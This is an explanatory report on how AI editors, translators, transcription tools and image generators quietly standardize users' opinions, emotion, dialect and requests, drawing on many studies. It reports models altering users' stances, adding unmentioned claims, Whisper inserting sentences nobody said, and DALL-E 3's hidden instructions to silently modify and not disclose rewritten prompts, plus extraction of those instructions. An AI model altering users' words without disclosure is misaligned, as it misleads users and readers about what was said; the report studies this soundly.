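Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among participants who used it to generate much of their text than among the 45 people without AI. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from, for example, 30% to about 51%.

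Participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it, so this comparison was not randomized. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 people would have given better evidence about cause. The trial also provides little evidence about editing, because the heavy users mostly asked the model to write.

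In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version based on the writer's full paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal, and the writers could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, they judged the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

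This is probably because these writers had always given the model a position to argue for. Someone who asks for an essay on whether money leads to happiness may not have given it one, so it would be natural for the model to cover both sides. Both results are therefore consistent with a model that responds to whatever task it receives in polished prose, though neither team tested this.

AI-assisted writing differed less from human writing when the model received more of the writer's own text, but a gap remained. The average difference across 20 of the rating scales was 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's rating, 6.0 when it received the full paragraph with a request to improve it, and 4.8 when the request was to rewrite it.

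### Edits to posts on contested topics

A model can make everyone sound more confident without favoring one side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits also favor particular sides. They asked nine models to improve Twitter posts and to turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts, covering 13 topics in all. The models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They told each model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

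The researchers used a group of five classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and defined bias as the score after editing minus the score before. All the models showed biases, mostly in similar directions. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, their summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that the edits favored gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and disfavored atheism and the death penalty.

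Many of the shifts made an existing opinion stronger. One person wrote that wanting to make the world better "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud statement about standing up for equality, which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97. Other edits moved a post to the opposite side. The next table shows the share of texts that switched sides in the more common direction, with the reverse rate in parentheses.

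| Topic and direction | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, against to in favor | 60.8% (0.4%) | 41.7% (1.2%) | 18.8% (0.9%) |
| Acknowledging climate change, against to in favor | 56.7% (6.4%) | 36.7% (4.1%) | 14.9% (0.6%) |
| Gun control, against to in favor | 31.6% (0.2%) | 22.5% (1.7%) | 20.8% (0.6%) |
| Death penalty, in favor to against | 21.8% (0.3%) | 13.8% (2.1%) | 11.2% (1.6%) |
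| Atheism, in favor to against | 19.3% (1.3%) | 10.6% (2.1%) | 1.5% (3.6%) |

Luna was an exception on atheism, where slightly more posts crossed in the other direction. It also reversed far fewer posts about feminism and climate change than the other two models did.

The highest rates probably overstate how often the models reversed an opinion. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time on the Twitter posts, and only 82% on those about feminism. They might classify a politer version of a hostile post as supportive. But some reversals are unmistakable. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice. Ministral turned a post that mocked alarm about melting ice, with the hashtag #climatechangehoax, into a sincere warning that ended in #ClimateAction. It apparently failed to detect the sarcasm, and it added a reference to "new research" that the writer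 hadn't mentioned.

Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded these reversals from their main analysis because few people would publish a post that contradicts their views. The biases remained after the exclusion. Smaller shifts are probably more important for silent normalization, since a writer who would notice #ProChoice at once might accept a somewhat stronger version of her own view.

Politics explains only part of the pattern. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favor of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which suggests that part of the bias is toward positive statements in general. Developers can't reliably find the bias by asking a model for its opinions, because the correlation between the opinions that models expressed and the direction of their edits was moderate, at 0.41. For example, the models produced favorable statements about atheism when asked but tended to edit posts against it.

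The same paper includes an example of a standard chosen by a developer. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that uses the chatbot Grok to add context to other people's posts. The researchers could recreate the feature only because X had published its instructions. They tried it on 78 posts about abortion, and Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. When they removed a line that asked for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives where necessary, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Grok was explaining posts rather than editing them, but the experiment shows how much one sentence from a developer can affect a model's output.

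### The simulated effect on public opinion

The edits in that study are measurements, while its findings about public opinion come from a simulation. The simulation adapts a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly combines a starting opinion with what their contacts appear to think:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' posts

The number λ measures how stubborn a person is, from 0 for someone who only follows their contacts to 1 for someone who never changes their mind. Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI editor that changes the opinion in a post before anyone else reads it. The editor's bias can build up because edited posts shift their readers' opinions, and the editor then further shifts the opinions in those readers' own posts.

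In a simplified version, the editor pulls every opinion toward a fixed point and keeps a share m of the original. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the editor's one-time bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. With λ = 0.1, it rises to about 4.7, because less stubborn people pass on more of the bias. The researchers also ran the simulation on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using edits measured from Gemma 3 12B. When 60% of users relied on the editor, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time bias.

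That figure is the largest the simulation produced across a range of settings. The simulation assumes that those users let the model edit everything they post and that people's opinions move toward whatever their contacts write. The experiment used no real people's opinions. It gives a reason to study small biases in widely used tools, but it can't predict how far any real population would move. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts, but it dropped the feature in 2026.

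### More emotional words and less anger

Research on emotion seems contradictory. A 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi and colleagues compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions that language models had rephrased. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the rephrased tweets were consistently more neutral, whether the originals were strongly positive or negative. Rephrased Amazon reviews also became more neutral, and the effect persisted when the researchers told the models to preserve the sentiment.

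Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions of the student essays contained more emotional language. Words with positive associations increased by 37 to 54%, and words with negative associations by 24 to 38%. Van Nuenen similarly found a 14% increase in emotion words.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. The two studies that found an increase used the same word list and measured how often emotional words appeared, whereas sentiment tools generally estimate whether a text is positive or negative overall. Suppose a complaint contains one positive word and six negative ones, and an edited version contains five positive and seven negative. The number of emotional words rises from 7 to 12, but the balance of positive and negative words moves from −5 to −2. The edited version would therefore be rated more emotional by the word count and more neutral by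 the sentiment tool.

The original texts also differed in how emotional they were, so an edit could remove more emotion from an angry tweet and add more to a student essay about self-driving cars. Röttger and colleagues checked for emotional differences by asking readers instead of counting words. Readers saw 9.1 points more hope and 4.2 points more excitement in the AI-assisted paragraphs, but 3.7 points less anger and 3.5 points less disgust. Overall, AI assistance seems to move text toward a pleasant, moderately expressive tone. This would also explain why very enthusiastic tweets became more neutral, which a simple preference for positive language would not.

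When a model removes anger from a text, it can also remove some of what the writer meant. A tenant who has complained three times about a broken boiler may want the fourth letter to sound angry. If a model makes the letter hopeful and courteous, it still describes the boiler but gives the landlord less reason to hurry.

### Dialect and the writer readers imagine

There is less evidence on how editing changes dialect, because most research on dialect looks at how models reply to people or suggest words. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to messages in ten varieties of English, including standard American and British English, African American English, Indian English and Nigerian English. The replies kept many more features of standard American English than of the non-standard varieties. Native speakers also rated replies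 to the non-standard varieties as 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than replies to the standard ones.

A reply in standard English doesn't replace anything the user wrote, so these results describe a default and not silent normalization. The models are also long out of date, though there is little reason to assume that newer ones have lost the underlying associations. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that grew up in multicultural cities and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. They asked models to pair words with groups of people. The models consistently linked Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, as Dutch participants did, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The study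 doesn't replicate the 2024 one or show what the models would do to a message in Straattaal, but it suggests that improving models' general ability won't by itself remove such associations.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. Writers could see and reject each suggestion, so no individual change was silent. But they couldn't see the overall tendency, which appears only in a comparison of many people's texts.

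AI editing may also change readers' impressions of the writer. In the British study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance multiplied by 4.1 the odds that readers judged a writer to be a native English speaker. If 80% of readers had thought so before, that would raise the figure to about 94%. Writers also seemed more educated and better paid. Many people would welcome this in a job application, but it is less welcome in a personal story or a statement to a local council, where the writer's background may be part of the message.

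None of these studies gave models finished texts in a range of dialects and counted which features survived an edit. The nearest evidence is van Nuenen's result for oral histories, where speech-like features declined the most. In one rewrite, the model removed "gonna" and most of the plain phrasing from an actuary's description of his job, making it read like a corporate brochure.

### Why models edit this way

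The models' preferences probably begin with the text they learn from. Developers commonly run automatic filters that score each page they collect for quality and discard the low scorers. Oldenhof and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that such filters disproportionately classed writing in non-standard varieties as low quality. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of those varieties to learn from, and may learn to treat the standard form as the likely one. The bias in the filters is well supported, but its contribution to any particular edit is an inference, since web text already favors standard varieties before filtering.

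People's judgments may strengthen a model's preference for typical phrasing during preference training, the later stage in which the model learns to give answers that raters or a reward model score highly. If raters like familiar, readable text, typical phrasing scores slightly higher even when it is no better.

The mathematics of a common training method shows how a small advantage can grow. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before this stage, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

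π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now suppose the reward has two parts, the answer's real quality q(y) and a bonus for familiarity, α × log π₀(y). The probability becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever raters favor familiar text, so likely answers become more likely. For example, a model might return the novelist's line as "She has finished it" with probability 60% and leave it as "She been finished it" with probability 40%, while raters consider the two equally good. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 4, which raises the odds of the standard version from 1.5 to about 5.1 and its probability from 60% to about 84%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training can make a model less likely to preserve a dialect even when raters don't dislike it.

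Zhang, Yu and colleagues made this argument in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) to explain why chatbots give such similar answers. They also found signs of the familiarity bonus in a public collection of human ratings. Among answers marked as equally correct, raters tended to prefer those to which a model without preference training assigned higher probability. The tests of reward models described earlier gave mixed results for dialect.

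The link between raters' preferences and how models edit remains unproven. Röttger and colleagues think these preferences are the most likely cause of the changes they found, and the writers in their study preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest the same cause more tentatively, and van Nuenen's design could not separate the effects of training data, preference training and hidden instructions. A direct test would compare one model's edits of the same texts before and after preference training.

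One of van Nuenen's measurements only partly fits the theory. He used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable the stories were. All three models made them more predictable when rewriting them, as the theory would suggest. But GPT-5.4, which had altered the 13 style markers least, produced the largest change, a 23% fall in GPT-2's measure of surprise. Gemini altered the markers most and reduced surprise by only 4.5%. A pull toward typical text may therefore explain why the models change text in the same direction, but not why some rewrite so much more than others.

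## How translation and transcription lose dialect and register

Someone who asks a chatbot to edit a paragraph can compare the result with what she wrote. People who use translation software often can't read the output, and many people who rely on captions can't hear the original. Translation and transcription tools also make more choices than an editor does, because they have to produce every word anew.

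### How a majority becomes a near-monopoly

Languages differ in what speakers must specify. English has one word for "you", while French has the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous". Anyone translating "Can you help me?" into French has to pick one, although the English sentence doesn't show which is right. A human translator can ask who is speaking to whom, but a system that receives only the sentence has to rely on its training data.

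Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the translations in that data use the formal "you" and 30% use the informal one. If a sentence contains no clue, the system gives the formal version a probability of 70%, and if it always picks the most likely form, it will choose the formal one every time. If 2% of sentences contain a strong sign of familiarity, such as the word "mate", the system will use the formal "you" in the other 98%.

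When a sentence gives no clue to formality, always choosing the formal version is right 70% of the time, while choosing at random in the same proportions as the training data is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who scores translations one by one therefore has good reason to prefer the likeliest form. The loss is visible only across thousands of translations, where the informal version, which human translators used three times in ten, has almost vanished.

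Many language models choose their words partly at random, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, or T. With two options of probability p and 1 − p, the chance of getting the first is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a sampling temperature of 1, the formal "you" keeps its 70% share. Its share rises to 84% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2, so a little randomness doesn't restore the original balance.

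### Rare words and repeated training

Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues found in *Lost in Translation* (2019) and a 2021 follow-up that both older statistical translation systems and neural networks favored common words and word forms, which made their output less diverse. In *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), Vanmassenhove gives an example from the follow-up. When the systems translated the English word "president" into French, they overused the masculine "président" and underused the feminine "présidente". After repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared.

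Human translators also simplify. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2012 comparison in which English translations used simpler language than texts originally written in English. It also cites 2013 research in which statistical translation systems lost more vocabulary than human translators did. Machines therefore seem to increase a loss that is normal in translation.

Repeatedly training new systems on earlier systems' output can make the loss permanent. Suppose half of a new system's training text comes from the system that always writes the formal "you", and half from human translators. The informal version's share of the training text falls from 30% to 15%. It will stay there as long as people keep supplying the other half, but rarer forms can disappear by chance. If a form has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing at each opportunity, and the training text contains 100,000 opportunities, there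 is a 37% chance that it won't appear, leaving the next system no example to learn from.

In her 2025 paper, Vanmassenhove argues that multilingual language models now pose this risk on a larger scale, because they write text as well as translate it, and later models learn from their output on the web. This is a position paper, and its warning about how people will write and speak is a forecast. She acknowledges that more practically minded researchers might see greater efficiency where she sees flattening. The word "présidentes" is hard to reconcile with that view, since French speakers need it to refer to several female presidents.

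Vanmassenhove also explains that the loss is easy to miss because a model has learned from millions of writers, so one of its texts may have a more varied vocabulary than a text by one person. The sameness appears only when researchers compare many texts. This fits van Nuenen's results for edited stories, which each became more varied but were harder to tell apart.

### Asking for Egyptian and getting standard Arabic

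Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing and the media, and regional dialects in everyday conversation. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested how language models from 2024 and 2025 translate English into Modern Standard Arabic and 15 dialects. One prompt asked only for Arabic, and the other named the variety. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one.

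| Variety of the human translation | Prompt asks for "Arabic" | Prompt names the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Tunisian | 25.3 | 36.1 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 48.5 | 48.2 |

A request for "Arabic" doesn't specify a variety, so the first column mostly shows what the model writes by default. The second column shows that the model could write in the dialects considerably better than its default output suggests.

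Other models still defaulted to the standard variety when the prompt named a dialect, which is much closer to silent normalization. The researchers checked 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic by hand and scored them separately for accuracy and dialect. EuroLLM-9B, a small European model, scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy but 36.4 for dialect. Jais-2-70B, which specializes in Arabic, scored 94.6 and 98.5. A tourist who asked EuroLLM for Egyptian Arabic would usually get a correct translation, but often in standard or mixed Arabic, and couldn't tell without knowing the language.

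The sample was small, and some models may have seen the test translations during training. The study also found that COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, usually gave standard Arabic higher scores than dialect, even when it had a human dialect translation for comparison. A developer who relied on it could reward a model for answering in the wrong variety, much as the usual score for grammar checkers can reward changes to dialect.

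Most of the models did better in the other direction, translating Arabic dialects into good English. As De Timmerman and colleagues found for AAE, understanding a dialect seems easier for models than writing it. But an accurate English translation can lose the dialect. If a politician switches from standard Arabic to Egyptian mid-speech to sound like one of the crowd, a translation entirely in standard English hides the switch.

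### Brazilian answers to Portuguese users

Models can also pull text from one standard variety toward another. European and Brazilian Portuguese are both standard varieties, but Brazilian text is much more common in training data. In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested which variety models use in conversation, where they face the same choice as in translation. They wrote 74 conversations that gave no hint of the user's variety and scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European).

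Without instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 15.3, while two newer Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, were more balanced at 49.2 and 63.7. When the first message asked for European Portuguese, the scores rose to 67.8, 98.0 and 99.8, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash also did the scoring, but a separate classifier gave it a similar score, 99.3.

When asked for European Portuguese, models that followed the instruction poorly at first tended to drift further toward Brazilian Portuguese as the conversation continued. Language experts who read a sample found that weaker models sometimes mixed Brazilian grammar with European vocabulary. These models also used Brazilian words, such as "ônibus" for bus instead of "autocarro". A user who asked for European Portuguese at the start might reasonably assume the instruction still applied three questions later.

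AI tools may reply with Brazilian influence even when the user writes in European Portuguese. *ALBA* (2026), another set of tests for European Portuguese, describes this influence as challenging to avoid. It gives that difficulty as a reason for creating the tests, not as one of their findings.

### Formality, slang and swearing

English "you" doesn't specify a level of formality, so translating it as "vous" is only a default. A German who writes "Kannst du mir helfen?" has specified one, since "du" is the familiar form. Some systems translate between two other languages by way of English, so the sentence becomes "Can you help me?" and may then become the formal "Pouvez-vous m'aider ?". That message would sound oddly distant to a French friend. Each step is a defensible translation, but together they replace the familiar form the writer chose with a formal one.

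Slang raises a similar problem. "I'm knackered" could become "Je suis crevé", which is about equally casual, or "Je suis fatigué", which is the neutral "I'm tired". The neutral version is safer because slang dates quickly and can sound wrong from a stranger, but a system that always chooses it will make casual and formal speakers sound alike.

A system can drop profanity because it learned from translators who toned down swearing, or because its developer chose to filter it. "The bloody boiler is broken again" may then become "the boiler is broken again", which removes the tenant's anger just as an editing model might.

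When captioning software replaces a word with asterisks or a blank, viewers can see that it has hidden something, though they may have to guess the word. That is closer to a disclosed change than deleting the word or substituting a milder one, which leaves a caption that looks complete. Hearing viewers may notice that such a caption differs from the audio, but deaf viewers may have no way to tell.

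Masking can also hide important information, so a filter that makes sense for a children's video is a poor choice for a transcript that somebody may use as evidence. Suppose an employee submits an automatic transcript of a meeting as part of a harassment complaint, and her manager's insult appears as a row of asterisks. The investigator can't tell whether it was a common swear word or a racial slur.

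### German dialects written as Standard German

Many dialects have no agreed spelling, so transcribing them involves choices, as translation does. Swiss German has no standard written form, and people in German-speaking Switzerland normally write in Standard German. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli therefore treat transcribing it as translation in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (2024). They tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on about 30 minutes of mock clinical interviews in preparation for a study on suicide prevention. In a survey, 28 German speakers rated the output about 4.4 out of 5 for both meaning and fluency.

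Whisper also made the speakers sound more concise. It often removed conjunctions and particles such as "halt" and "einfach", which add little information but affect the tone. One speaker said that something was "ein bisschen beides" (a bit of both), and Whisper wrote only "beides" (both). The researchers suggest that its training text may have been more concise than the speech. One transcript ended with an invented subtitle credit, which suggests that some of that text came from subtitles.

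*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) presents four hours of children's stories read aloud in dialects from across Bavaria, with transcripts in both dialect and Standard German. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German transcript. Even the best Whisper model had a word error rate of 31% on the dialects, compared with 9% on Standard German speech.

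The researchers then took one story from each region, sorted its words by how the dialect differed from the standard, and checked what the model had written.

| Difference from Standard German | Standard form | Other acceptable wording | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation or word form | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Article before a name ("the Mathilda") | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Word order | 0% | 82% | 18% |
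| Choice of word | 8% | 30% | 63% |

Whisper mostly standardized spelling while keeping features of dialect grammar that are acceptable in informal German. It rarely replaced a dialect word with its standard equivalent, and more often got the word wrong. In one sentence, it transcribed an instruction to spread out and search using words that mean "swarmers" and "reading". Some rows cover only a few dozen words, but they show that a transcript close to Standard German can combine faithful spelling, preserved grammar and nonsense.

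Software design affects the balance between preserving dialect and avoiding mistakes. Whisper uses the words it has already written to help predict the next one, as a language model does. Models without this component produced spellings closer to the dialect. But *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found that adding a language model reduced incorrect transcriptions of the words under study from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of those errors in which the system had chosen a similar-sounding word fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. The same trade-off arose with the spelling checker and "finna".

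### Misheard words and rewritten grammar

The usual measure of transcription can't separate these outcomes. The word error rate compares a transcript with a reference transcript, normally one made by a person:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference

In African American English (AAE), a speaker can leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "She happy". If the software writes "She is happy", it has rewritten the dialect as standard English. The error rate is 50%, because the software added one word to the two the speaker said. Mishearing the sentence as "She happen" gives the same error rate, because one of the two words is wrong. A reader would probably notice the misheard word but not the added "is".

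Misheard words can be a problem even when grammar plays little part. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) tested an open-source system on 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions that sounded like the original, and they often affected verbs and names. These are mainly plain errors rather than normalization, unless they consistently favor a particular form.

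When people speak African American English (AAE), missing verbs affect transcription accuracy more than simplified word endings do. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five open-source speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. When speakers left out "is" or "are", the error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher. When they shortened a word, such as "test" to "tes'", the systems were more likely to get that word wrong, but the effect on the whole utterance was small.

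Either adding the missing verb or general confusion over an unfamiliar sentence would produce such a result, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The five systems were also small or several years old, though the problem isn't confined to old systems. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

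Transcription software sometimes mistakes a dialect phrase for a similar-sounding standard one. In a 2020 study that Mojarad and Tang describe, Martin and Tang explained how software can turn "be comin'" into "became", which changes a statement about something that happens regularly into one about the past.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts of African American English* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring rewritten grammar. The researchers obtained six transcripts of the same ten hours of speech, four from people and two from software. Even the human transcripts differed from one another by 10 to 20%. The largest category of differences they identified was hesitations, repetitions and false starts. The second largest was grammar that distinguishes AAE from standard English, while contractions and forms such as "gonna"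 accounted for very few.

The researchers suspect that a style guide was part of the cause. Rev, a transcription company, told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". These instructions conflict for a sentence like "She happy", and a transcriber who learned at school that it is wrong may add the verb. Rev also trained its software on its transcribers' work, so the software could learn the same standard. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Rev's own transcripts differed from each other in grammar nearly as much as they differed from a transcript by linguists who knew the dialect.

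### What courts, clinics and researchers lose

In court, a small change in grammar can alter testimony. Suppose a witness says of two suspects, "They been left", stressing "been" to mean that they left long ago. If the transcript reads "They've left", a reader could think the suspects left a minute earlier. When the witness later says that they left in the morning, a lawyer could accuse her of contradicting herself. The recording would settle the matter, but only if someone doubted the transcript and checked.

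Standardizing a witness's speech can also benefit the witness. Heuser and colleagues point out that someone speaking at a trial might prefer to see "going to" in the record instead of "gonna". That change makes the witness sound more formal but, unlike "They've left", doesn't change the facts.

One interviewee in the Swiss test said "weil ich dann halt wieder auf mich gestellt bin", roughly "because then I'm just on my own again". Whisper left out "dann halt", which conveys some resignation. Dolev and colleagues reasonably say that such particles seldom affect whether a statement is true, but a psychiatrist assessing a patient's mood may still want them.

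The plain errors were more dangerous. Whisper changed the time one person got up from quarter past six to 4:15, and changed a small evening meal into a huge one. Four of the 16 transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had said. In one, where a woman described her mother's death, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". A doctor could draw the wrong conclusions about a patient's sleep or eating from such changes, and the altered sentences are ordinary enough that the doctor could miss the errors.

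Researchers who study dialect lose data when transcription software standardizes speech. A linguist who used automatic transcripts to count how often speakers leave out "is" would undercount if the software had added the missing verbs. Verena Platzgummer, who studies language in society and speaks a South Tyrolean dialect, would like automatic transcripts in dialect for her research. She and her colleagues note that speech tools that produce South Tyrolean dialect remain largely unexplored.

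Speakers may standardize their own words before the software produces any text. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study in which African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel "othered" and that they changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them.

### When readers want a standard text

Many people want the standard language that these tools produce. Swiss viewers expect subtitles in Standard German because people in Switzerland normally write in it. Platzgummer and colleagues discuss a 2024 survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who cared more about software that accepts dialect than about software that produces it. Ducceschi and Franzini responded to local demand in South Tyrol by adapting Whisper to the dialects there so that it could subtitle recordings in Standard German. The adaptation reduced the word error rate from 56% to 12%, and a heritage project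 now uses the model on archive material.

Standard text also reaches more people. Readers from Hamburg can follow the archive's subtitles, and other software can translate them. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) describes tools built to turn Arabic dialects into the standard variety, using prompts that name both the dialect and the standard. Someone who chooses such a tool has asked for the change, so the normalization isn't silent.

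The argument is strongest when readers mainly want the content and know that the text is in a different variety from the speech. It doesn't apply to the tourist who asked for Egyptian Arabic, or to a reader in Lisbon, who already has a standard variety and gains nothing from a Brazilian one. It is also weak for AAE, which people write in novels and in messages to friends.

Standardizing a dialect's grammar in a transcript doesn't work when the exact words are evidence. Heuser and colleagues suggest that customers should be able to choose whether a transcript keeps the dialect's grammar or uses standard constructions. A television company and a defense lawyer could then get different transcripts of the same recording, each suited to its purpose.

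## Hidden rewriting of requests to image generators

Many image generators also rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. The rewritten prompt passes from one program to another, so the user sees only its effect on the image.

### From the prompt to the picture

The best-documented example is DALL-E 3, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the steps. When a user types a request, or prompt, into ChatGPT, a language model (then GPT-4) writes a new description, following instructions from OpenAI that the user doesn't see. DALL-E 3 generates an image from this description, and automatic filters can block the text or the finished image. Because DALL-E 3 never receives the original request, it can't restore details that GPT-4 dropped, and it treats details that GPT-4 added the same as those the user asked for.

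Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who used DALL-E 3 through its cloud service, shows how much rewriting can add to a prompt. The original prompt was "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten one has more than 80 words and adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published what appear to be ChatGPT's hidden instructions for using DALL-E 3. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but ChatGPT produced the same text for different accounts, so the model probably did not invent them. The instructions told ChatGPT to translate requests into English, write more than three sentences per description, and specify each person's descent and gender. They also told it not to list or mention the descriptions before or after generating the images,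 although another line asked for a plain-text summary of them. The instruction about celebrities began "Silently modify descriptions" and applied even when the user asked for the prompt to be left unchanged.

### Detail, policy and the people in the picture

Developers rewrite prompts to add detail, enforce their policies and change who appears in the picture. The examples below come from Microsoft's guide, OpenAI's system card and *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024), which tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024.

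| Purpose | Original request | Effect of the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | A watercolor of the Seattle skyline | Added a sunset and landmarks |
| Policy compliance | Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing the ukulele | Replaced his name with "a political leader" |
| Who is depicted | "A group of rich people" | Asked for "a diverse group" |

Added detail mostly supplies what the user left out. When Baum and Villasenor asked for a banana, the rewritten prompt specified a ripe, unpeeled one on a white background. The picture needed a background and they hadn't mentioned one, so this was a default, not silent normalization. Adding detail also has a technical purpose, because OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on long, descriptive captions. But extra detail can override a request that was already complete, such as when a designer asks for a bare skyline in three brushstrokes and the rewritten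 prompt adds Mount Rainier.

Replacing Kim Jong-un with "a political leader" is silent normalization if nobody tells the user, because a name is about as specific as a request can be. OpenAI tested its safeguards on 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, taken from an early trial. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, other safeguards blocked 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. Some of those prompts may never have named anybody, so not all of these pictures were necessarily substitutions. Still, under the same policy, one user could get a refusal and another a picture of a stranger. The second user might think the software was bad at faces and keep trying.

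Changes to who appears in an image are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the request already specified. "A portrait of a veterinarian" leaves the person's race and gender open. A request about tiny potato kings involves no people, yet an early version of DALL-E 3's rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potatoes. Adding a single word can also affect the rest of the picture. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the scenery behind him changed too.

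### The sign test on DALL-E 2

OpenAI was already adding words to prompts before DALL-E 3. In July 2022, it announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked.

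Users discovered that words were being added to their DALL-E 2 prompts by submitting unfinished sentences. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that said "FEMALE". OpenAI's software had probably added a word to the end of each prompt. In a prompt like "a firefighter", the extra word would change only the person shown, but in Zhang's prompt it completed the sentence, so DALL-E 2 painted it on the sign.

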